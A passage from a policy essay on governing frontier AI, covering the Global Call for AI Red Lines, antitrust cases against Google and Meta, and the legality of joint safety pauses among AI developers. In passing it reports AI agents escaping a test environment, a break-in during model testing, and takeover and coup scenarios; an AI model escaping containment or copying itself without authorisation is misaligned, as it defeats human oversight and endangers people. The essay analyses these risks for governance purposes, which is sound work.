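Red lines are one way for states to meet the duty. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, defines them as specific bans on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its examples include systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that cannot be shut down immediately if humans lose control of them. It leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats.

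More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. So has the Chinese developer Z.ai, as an organisation.

Red lines are useful to human rights lawyers because an inspector can check compliance without settling how probable a catastrophe is. A tester can find out whether a model is able to copy itself to another server, even though nobody can say whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 5%. If a state backed the bans with licences, audits and penalties, as the campaign proposes, it would also have the laws and deterrence that *Öneryıldız* requires. The ban on help with weapons of mass destruction would implement what General Comment No. 36 already calls for. Courts would be unlikely to order a state to adopt red lines, since it may choose other effective means of protecting life.

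Such lines are hard to draft. The Hugging Face break-in might not have crossed any of the campaign's sample lines. One bans the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, but OpenAI did not choose to release the models, and a platform for sharing software may not count as critical infrastructure. A line that covered the incident would have to apply to testing and specify the containment a developer must have in place before testing begins.

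Verification is difficult too. The campaign cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Those inspectors can weigh chemicals, but inspectors of an AI model would need the developer's cooperation to test it and would have to repeat the tests after each update.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It also suggests two smaller steps by the same date, either of which would begin negotiations. The General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming the red lines, or ministers from willing states could issue a joint statement.

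The deadline has no legal force, but delay can itself breach the duty to protect life. In *Cannavacciuolo* the European Court of Human Rights criticised Italy for having no systematic way of identifying the polluted areas before 2013, although the authorities had by then known about all the significant aspects of the problem for almost two decades. States may have less time than that to respond to the risks from AI.

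In late November, governments were still at an early stage of work on a framework for managing AI risks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on them to begin discussing one at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted them to finish it within a year and include independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway had issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which a Finnish minister said the summit had heeded (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). The summit's own call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

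The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). With five weeks left before the campaign's deadline, a binding agreement looked unachievable, though a resolution or a ministerial statement was still possible. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline he set.

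## Competition law and the size of AI companies

The right to life hardly applies to the dominance scenario, which could happen without anyone dying. Competition law, called antitrust in the United States, is the only general body of law aimed at concentrated private power itself. Unlike the human rights treaties, it binds companies directly. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law, compared with 3% for a developer of general-purpose models under the AI Act. An American court can order a company to sell part of its business.

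But size alone is legal, even for a company that wins 90% of a market with a better product. Leaving aside agreements between rivals, a large company can break competition law by merging or by abusing a dominant position. In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolization, which has two elements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). The company must have monopoly power, meaning that it can profitably charge well above the competitive price. It must also have gained or kept that power by something other than "competition on the merits".

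EU law is somewhat stricter than American law. Its courts presume that a company with half the market is dominant, while American courts usually look for a share of at least 60%. EU law also forbids a dominant company from imposing unfair terms on its customers, whereas American monopoly law deals almost entirely with conduct that shuts out rivals.

### The concentration index

Authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred companies with 1% each scores 100.

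| Situation | Shares (%) | Index | Merger review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000 | no |
| The two smallest merge | 40, 30, 30 | 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400 | yes |
| The 20% company wins all the smallest one's customers | 40, 30, 30 | 3,400 | no |

The merger adds 400 points, twice the product of the two shares (2 × 20 × 10). Under the US agencies' 2023 guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800, though the companies can try to prove otherwise. This merger would far exceed both thresholds. In the last row, customers end up with the same three suppliers and the same shares, but there is no merger to review because no company has bought another.

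The index also depends on which companies count as rivals. Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity the five frontier developers use. If those five are the whole market, their shares of that capacity give an index of about 2,200, which is highly concentrated. If the market is all the world's AI computing, they add only about 325 points. Neither number would settle a case, because computing capacity is a poor stand-in for sales, but lawyers do dispute the boundaries of a market much more than the arithmetic.

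### Partnerships that are not mergers

The best-known independent AI developers have relied on money and chips from companies that compete with them. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition agencies, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and all three cloud companies also develop their own AI models. The investors received equity, a share of revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The staff thought the partnerships might affect other companies' access to computing capacity and engineers.

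The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration, which took office three days after the report was published.

Merger law is hard to apply to such deals because it depends on a change of control. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gone on to control it, so there was no new merger to review. The authority had taken a broader view of Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, a smaller developer. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid to license its technology, and the authority treated this as a merger but cleared it.

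### Google's search monopoly and its terms on AI

The American case with the most consequences for AI began in 2020, when the Justice Department sued Google over its search engine. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine. Google paid Apple alone $20 billion in 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out Mehta's reasoning. Rivals that could not reach users lacked the search data they needed to improve, so Google stayed better and the phone makers kept choosing it.

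Generative AI played little part when the case began, but it features throughout the final judgment of 5 December 2025, which imposes a six-year regime, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025). Google may not make exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app. It also may not stop a partner from offering a rival AI product or tie payments to keeping Gemini on a device for more than a year, according to the text of the ruling in Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*. Google must give competitors a one-time copy of some of its search index and certain data on how people use it, and supply them with search results and advertisements for five years. In the first year a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries, and the limit then falls so that competitors have a reason to build their own indexes.

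AI companies can qualify for these remedies if they plan to compete in search or search advertising and meet security and privacy standards, so a frontier developer such as OpenAI could obtain Google's data. Mehta wanted to keep Google from using "the same anticompetitive playbook" for AI. Competition law here treats such a developer as a challenger that needs help, which makes sense for search but does nothing to limit the developer's own power.

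The judge refused two stronger remedies. He did not order Google to sell Chrome, because the link between the illegal contracts and the monopoly was too weak to justify a sale, and the government has not appealed that point. He also refused to ban all payments for default placement. He accepted that a ban could stimulate competition, but he feared it would harm the device makers and browser companies that rely partly on the payments, and reduce "consumer welfare", although he could not predict either with any certainty. The government is appealing his refusal to ban the payments.

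The campaign group American Economic Liberties Project argues in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) that Google is repeating the tactic in AI. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would underpin Apple's own AI models. Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

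A second federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, had found that Google also broke the law in online advertising. On 2 September 2026 she ordered it to change its advertising system but refused the break-up the government had asked for (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). She considered a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*).

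### Why the case against Meta failed

US agencies have tried three times to break up a large technology company and lost each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Of these defeats, the FTC's case against Meta is the most instructive for AI because the outcome depended on how fast a market can change.

Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both deals at the time and let them through. In 2020 it sued, alleging that Meta had bought two potential rivals to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market that contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe.

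By the time of the trial in 2025, people used Facebook and Instagram mostly to watch videos posted by strangers. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). Judge James Boasberg therefore considered whether TikTok and YouTube were substitutes. When Facebook and Instagram went down for several hours in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of other apps. When India banned TikTok in 2020, people there used Facebook and Instagram more. On 18 November 2025 he ruled that all four apps competed with one another and that Meta had no monopoly. The FTC appealed, and in October 2026 it was still trying to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

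A leading AI developer could make this defence even more easily. Its lawyers would point to the open models that trail it by about three months, and to what customers did during its last outage. If they switched to a Chinese model, that model would count as part of the market. The FTC also had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, five years after the case began, regardless of its position in 2012.

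The government could have sued Meta under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which covers past acquisitions and does not require proof of monopoly power. The Congressional Research Service thinks the finding that Meta was not a monopolist would not have defeated such a suit. A Senate bill, S. 130, would go further and bar any company with more than half of a market from buying a likely competitor. That would matter if a dominant AI developer started buying smaller ones, but not if it outgrew them.

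### Europe's law for gatekeepers

The EU does have a law that can apply because of a company's size. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 imposes obligations on "gatekeepers", very large companies that control an important route between businesses and consumers, without requiring proof of abuse. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it meets criteria that include having a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and either at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion. The law covers only listed kinds of service, which include search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models as such.

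On 16 July 2026 the European Commission made two decisions on Google under the Digital Markets Act (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). One requires Google to open Android to rival AI assistants. About 60% of EU users have Android phones, and the Commission had found that assistants other than Gemini got only restricted access to key features. Users will be able to choose another assistant, wake it by voice and have it act inside apps, for instance to book a taxi (Stan, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The other decision requires Google to share anonymised data on searches and clicks, and chatbots with a search function can apply for it, according to BTW Media. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027 and make the first changes to Android in July 2027 (Law Society Gazette, *Google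 must act on EU DMA guidance*, 2026).

Google keeps some control because rivals must pass a certification scheme that it runs before they can use five of the Android features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this as a return of discretion that the Commission's April draft had ruled out. Security is a decent reason to certify software that can read a screen and press buttons, but it is less obvious why the gatekeeper should do the certifying.

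These decisions carried no penalty, because they spell out what Google must do in future. A week later the Commission fined Google €890 million in two decisions about its search results and its app store (Sorainen, 2026), about a quarter of one per cent of its parent company's 2025 revenue. On 2 July the EU's top court had also upheld a €4.125 billion fine in an older case about Android (PPC Land, 2026). The size of the fines may matter less than the number of decisions. Google now has two non-compliance decisions under the DMA, and three within eight years let the Commission investigate a gatekeeper for systematic non-compliance. If the Commission finds that, it can order the company to sell a business.

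In November 2025 the Commission also began to examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. That question is probably more important for the dominance scenario than any of the Google decisions, because a ministry can change its AI model much faster than its cloud provider.

### Can rights count in a competition case?

In Europe, human rights can count in competition cases when another law, such as data protection law, protects them. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, forbade Facebook (now Meta) to combine its own data on users with data about them from Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites unless they freely agreed. The authority argued that Facebook's terms, which allowed this, broke data protection law and that Facebook could impose them because it was dominant. Meta replied that data protection was outside a competition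 authority's remit.

In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt*, decided on 4 July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice largely sided with the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. The court held that a competition authority may find that a dominant company has breached data protection rules if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. The authority must cooperate with data protection regulators and may not contradict their decisions. The court added that a company's dominance is relevant to whether its users' consent is free. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024, after Meta had given users more control over how it combined their data.

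Suppose a dominant AI provider required every hospital that used its model to hand over patients' records for training. The Bundeskartellamt would have a good case, and it could act for all the patients at once, so none of them would need to sue. The same reasoning has not been tested on discrimination law, though it is hard to see why it should stop at data protection. The reasoning applies only to dominant companies, so a provider with 15% of the market and identical terms would have to deal only with the data protection regulator.

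American courts are much less open to this. In 1979 the Supreme Court described the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription", and judges have mostly taken that to mean prices, output and quality. The older understanding was broader. Senator John Sherman said in 1890 that a nation that would not put up with a king should not put up with a king over the necessaries of life. In 1945 the appeals judge Learned Hand wrote that Congress had also been concerned about the helplessness of individuals before great concentrations of capital. A lawyer who relied on this older understanding today would probably lose.

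Amnesty International wants governments to go further than the Bundeskartellamt. In August 2025 it called on them to use competition law as a human rights tool and to break up large technology companies, naming Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It argued that their market power is itself a cause of abuses, since people who cannot do without a service cannot refuse its surveillance. That is a fair explanation of why the abuses persist, but it is harder for a court to apply. A court can prohibit a contract it finds illegal, but it has no measure for deciding when a company is too powerful for people's rights.

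Marciniak describes concentration as private governance and argues that authorities should examine chips, cloud contracts, models and access to users together rather than one market at a time, because several apparently competing models may all run on the same cloud. He considers competition enforcement necessary but not sufficient. He also proposes that public bodies refuse to buy systems they cannot supervise or replace, and that governments pay for computing capacity that universities and regulators can use to check the companies' claims. These two proposals would do more for the welfare claimant in Ghana than a break-up would, because her problem is that nobody outside the company can test the model.

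### When the service is free and getting better

One company could come to dominate the AI market without anyone breaking competition law. For example, a developer could offer a free assistant that is slightly better than the rest. Schools might adopt it first, then ministries and newspapers. If the assistant improved every year and the paid version got cheaper, the developer could have 70% of the market after six years without ever buying a rival or signing an exclusive contract.

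The company's market share is high enough for monopoly power, but a plaintiff would also need to show anticompetitive conduct, and there is none. Harm to consumers would also be hard to show. In the Meta case, the FTC argued that a free app's real price rises when the app gets worse, and pointed to the growing number of advertisements. The judge found that the advertisements had become more relevant and that the apps had improved overall. By the same reasoning, the FTC's argument would fail against a free assistant that gets better each year.

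The plaintiff could call the free service predatory pricing. In the United States, the plaintiff would have to show that the developer prices below cost and has a good prospect of recovering its losses later by raising prices. EU law does not require proof of recovery, so the claim would be stronger there. But if the developer can run the assistant cheaply enough to cover its costs from paying customers, the claim fails in both places.

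An AI company decides how its assistant answers questions about elections, strikes and the company itself. Its political influence grows with each new user, but none of the tests in competition law measures that influence.

Merger law does take political power into account in one industry, the media. British ministers can intervene in a media merger to preserve a range of owners. In 2018 the competition authority found that Fox's proposed takeover of the broadcaster Sky would give the Murdoch family too much influence over public opinion and politics, even though it raised no ordinary competition problem, and recommended that Fox sell Sky News. A legislature could write a similar test for AI systems that many people rely on for information. The test would apply only to mergers unless the legislature extended it to growth without mergers. It would also leave a politically sensitive decision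 to ministers, who may have their own preferences about what an AI assistant tells voters.

### Should governments break up AI companies?

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so breaking up an AI developer has a cost that breaking up a chain of shops does not. If a model costs $10 billion and has 100 million paying customers, each customer has to contribute $100. If the company is split into two rivals that each train their own model for 50 million customers, each customer has to contribute $200 or accept a weaker model. Marciniak agrees that large companies can innovate faster and make advanced tools widely available, and he does not want to prevent scale that brings real benefits.

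The argument applies to splitting a developer in two, but much less to separating its model business from its cloud, phone and search businesses, because a company can train a model without owning any of those. OpenAI and Anthropic trained frontier models on rented computers. Governments have imposed such separations before. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's.

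Companies also argue that breaking them up would strengthen their Chinese competitors. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included this argument in case he was asked about breaking up Facebook. It has more force in AI, where the best Chinese model is only about three months behind. The leading American developer could lose its lead if a reorganisation distracted it for half a year. But the US Defense Department made a similar argument in 1981, when it cited national security in urging the Justice Department to drop its case against the telephone monopoly AT&T. The government broke AT&T up in 1984 anyway, and American telecommunications did not collapse. One precedent from a slower industry proves little, but it is a reason to ask for evidence when a company claims that its size is a matter of national defence.

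Safety researchers worry that a break-up could put dangerous capabilities in more hands. Two successor companies would each have the original company's model, so both would need good security, and managers at both would be under pressure to release first. A regulator would also have more sites to inspect. This is a serious drawback for models that can help make a pathogen or break into hospital computer systems, and it weighs against any remedy that would make a company share the weights of its best model.

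Most remedies would not do that. Separating a cloud business from a model, for example, leaves the weights where they were. The Google judgment restricts even search data to competitors that meet security standards, so a court could set much stricter conditions for anything more sensitive. Concentration is also dangerous, because the takeover scenario is worst when a single company is years ahead of everyone who might resist it. Having several developers of similar strength gives some protection against that.

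In the United States, the choice between breaking up a company and ordering it to open up to rivals is largely theoretical for now, because judges have refused to order a break-up even after finding that a company broke the law. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. Orders to open up are more likely, and some authorities can issue them quickly. In December 2025, five months after opening a case against Meta, Italy's competition authority told the company to suspend terms that would have kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp.

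## Safety agreements between rival companies

Competition law does not penalize a company merely for outgrowing its rivals, but it is much stricter with rivals that agree to stop competing. This complicates AI safety, because a frontier developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, while an agreement among several developers to slow down may be illegal.

### What the law forbids

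Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and a plaintiff first has to prove that there was an agreement, which can be informal. Companies that independently do the same thing have not agreed, even if each expects the others to follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint against telephone companies because it described little more than parallel behaviour.

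Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal *per se*, which means the judge will not hear any justification. For most other agreements, judges apply the "rule of reason" and compare the harm to competition with the benefits. Victims can claim three times their losses.

A joint promise to slow down looks like a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that judges ordinarily condemn such limits outright. Because a sports league cannot exist unless competitors agree on some rules, the Court still weighed the NCAA's limits on televised college football before ruling against the association. AI developers could argue that their industry also needs joint rules, since one careless company can endanger everyone.

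Even when a judge weighs an agreement's benefits, safety may not count as one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues discuss the same case in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), but think AI companies can work together lawfully if they follow the right procedures.

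The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a full agreement, and its examples of banned conduct include limiting technical development. A pause could therefore breach it quite easily. But the EU has no *per se* rule. Companies can defend any agreement by showing that it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts companies no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition.

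### How risky each kind of cooperation is

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examine fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies under EU law, which applies to American developers with customers in Europe. They conclude that such cooperation should avoid serious legal trouble if it is carefully designed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, covers American law and is more worried about the legal risks. The ratings below are approximate and depend on the details of each agreement.

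| Cooperation | Legal risk | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Telling rivals about a dangerous capability | Low | Mentioning prices, release dates or future products |
| Common safety tests | Low to moderate | A test designed to make a smaller competitor fail |
| A joint pause | High, unless a law requires it | Binding commitments and penalties between companies |
| Helping a rival that gets ahead | High once the rival accepts | A promise to stop competing |

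In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement, though it has published few details. Warning rivals that a model can break into a common browser gives them little commercial advantage, but also sharing the model's planned release date tells them how long they can delay their own without falling behind.

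OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of antitrust law may explain this limit, and the International Center for Law & Economics repeats the point in comments to regulators. The evidence for this is thin, because commercial reasons alone could have led each company to keep its unreleased models from its main competitor.

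Shared safety tests carry more antitrust risk if companies use them to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting to vote down plastic pipe. The Supreme Court refused to grant them immunity from an antitrust claim. A test that only the largest developers could afford, or one that open-weight models failed by definition, would invite a similar claim.

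Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, have made the most detailed proposal for a joint pause. Under their proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself, a great deal if the companies sign a contract, and an intermediate level if each contracts separately with the same auditor. The commitments, notices and penalties that make a pause effective are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

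Competition authorities have accused carmakers of using cooperation on cleaner technology to hold it back. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American manufacturers of using joint research on pollution controls to delay them, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to avoid competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers' cooperation, an AI pause would aim to make products safer, but the companies would still be agreeing to hold back technology.

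OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A one-sided promise is not an agreement, but Felstead thinks the arrangement could break the Sherman Act once the rival accepted the help. Hua and Belfield treat the clause as a long-term strategy that might require a company effectively to shut down. Even in the EU, the clause would be hard to defend if only one serious developer remained, because some competition has to survive.

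### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of subscribers across the United States. Huamani (2026) reported the case for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Six days before the suit, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

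The plaintiffs say that this was an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, or to a company slowing down by itself. OpenAI, for example, was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a test environment, according to a headline in Fortune (2026).

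The claim is weakest on whether there was an agreement. Four executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything, and under *Twombly* a judge can dismiss a case that shows only parallel statements. American law also protects companies that lobby the government together, and much of Amodei's proposal needed government support. The plaintiffs would also have to put a dollar value on progress that never happened.

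But a company's lawyers have to plan for losing the case. Suppose a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 50 million people. They would lose $600 million a year, which a court would triple to $1.8 billion. By early December 2026 there were no reports of a ruling.

### The debate over a waiver

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks parts of the second step are legally difficult. He wants the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety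 conversations", though he says the government need not take part in them.

Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since companies can already share safety research and run some joint tests. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks the law allows more cooperation than the argument over a waiver suggests. Companies have much less legal room to agree on limits to the pace of progress.

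The antitrust waiver had little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse".

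Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage and spare every participant some of the cost of competing. These incentives are a good reason not to let the companies design the slowdown, but they don't affect whether the danger is real.

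Congress has considered something narrower. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a limited exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill before the negotiations changed course. A separate bill from July, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt some cooperation on security. Its definition of unauthorised access covers stealing a model's weights, tampering with a model, and querying it systematically to copy its abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for a targeted exemption because American companies are not working together to stop such copying. Cooperation on security is easier to justify than a pause, because it would protect the companies' models without limiting what customers can buy.

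In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. Most of those quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber did not say how many experts it quoted or name them beside their answers, so the answers can't be treated as a survey. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to prevent safety risks, and preferred regulation in advance.

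Guidance would fill a gap. In December 2024 the two US competition agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and free-market groups such as CEI and the Mercatus Center have asked the agencies to cover AI safety work. But guidance does not bind the courts, so subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

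### More rivals or fewer?

Rules against safety agreements between rival companies protect people from private power, but they also keep the companies racing each other. Having more developers makes the dominance and takeover scenarios less likely, because customers and governments can refuse to deal with any one of them. It also makes the accident scenario more likely, because each developer has more competitors who might overtake it while it tests a model.

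Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the second half of this into a simple model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a team can move faster by skimping on safety. If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, each chooses a safety level of

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

Here s is the chance that the winner's AI is safe, n is the number of teams, and μ is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team does not mind a rival winning safely and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster.

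| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Skill (μ) | Chance that the AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 100% |

In a simple model of a race between four AI companies, halving the enmity between them improves safety as much as halving their number, and it leaves all four in the market. This is the best theoretical argument for having rivals cooperate rather than merge. A promise to help whoever is ahead, or to share the profits, would reduce enmity. The real race is more complicated, because it has no single finish line and companies can keep competing after one of them gets ahead.

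In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities and their own. So developers may do better to share their safeguards than their progress, and competition lawyers would also advise them to keep their progress private.

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a race to build advanced AI or a concentration of power is the greater danger. Those most worried about racing want joint pauses, and some have proposed a single international project for the most advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, and that this would be easier if one project were far ahead of the rest.

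Much of the disagreement is about what a company would do with a lead. Having fewer rivals has some value if the company would spend the extra time on safety, but none if it would use that time to extend its power. Researchers also disagree about who is racing. Merging American developers would not end a race with Chinese ones, which are only months behind.

A company can also affect the race by leading it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful leader can pull competitors up to its own safety standards, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify that speedup, and that a company can set an example from second place. At least the second point seems right, since Amodei himself says that a company that is not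 leading still has this effect, though a weaker one.

### Could a human rights duty justify an exemption?

A government could cite its duty to protect life as a reason to let rival AI developers agree to a pause. Legislatures have put rights ahead of competition before. A strike is an agreement to limit the supply of labour, but the US Congress began exempting unions from antitrust law in 1914. That exemption protects the weaker side of a bargain, however, while frontier developers include some of the world's richest companies.

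The developers could not claim an exemption themselves, because the duty belongs to the state and American courts will not apply the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights without a statute. A government can also meet its duty better by requiring the precaution by law. As Felstead says, companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. A statute also binds developers that would have refused to sign an agreement. Amodei's November essay moves in this direction by outlining legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself.

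The case for an exemption is stronger if a government refuses to regulate, because it would then be leaving companies in control of a danger to life while forbidding them to work together to reduce it. One of the Chamber's experts objected that if agencies accept one benefit unrelated to competition, they will have to consider many others. That is a good argument against letting agencies and judges decide, but a weaker one against a narrow exemption from Congress, which can limit the exemption to a named danger.

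EU law comes closer to allowing a defence based on rights. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies may agree on measures solely to comply with precise requirements in a binding treaty, such as a ban on child labour, even where a government fails to enforce them. The right to life is too general to qualify. A treaty that prohibited a specific kind of AI test might qualify, which is another practical reason to negotiate red lines.

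### Keeping safety talks from becoming a cartel

An agreement's terms are a fairly good guide to its purpose. If developers agree that outside specialists must check the containment before any hacking test, the rule slows them down and gives them no obvious way to raise prices. If they agree to release only one major model a year, they all save money whether or not the models are dangerous. A pause meant for safety should therefore begin when a model fails a published test and end when the developer has fixed the problem.

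The companies could also keep commercial information from one another by each sending its test results to an independent auditor, who would tell the others only what they need to act. Smaller developers and open-weight developers should be able to join on the same terms, so that the largest companies cannot write rules that only they can meet.

Amodei's suggestion that the government need not take part is the weakest part of the waiver. The leaders of the few companies that could attempt a takeover would meet regularly with no official present. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a better model. It lets the US government sponsor agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust suits, but officials have to supervise the meetings and the competition agencies can monitor them. In 2020 the government used the Act to let companies coordinate supplies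 of medical equipment during the pandemic.

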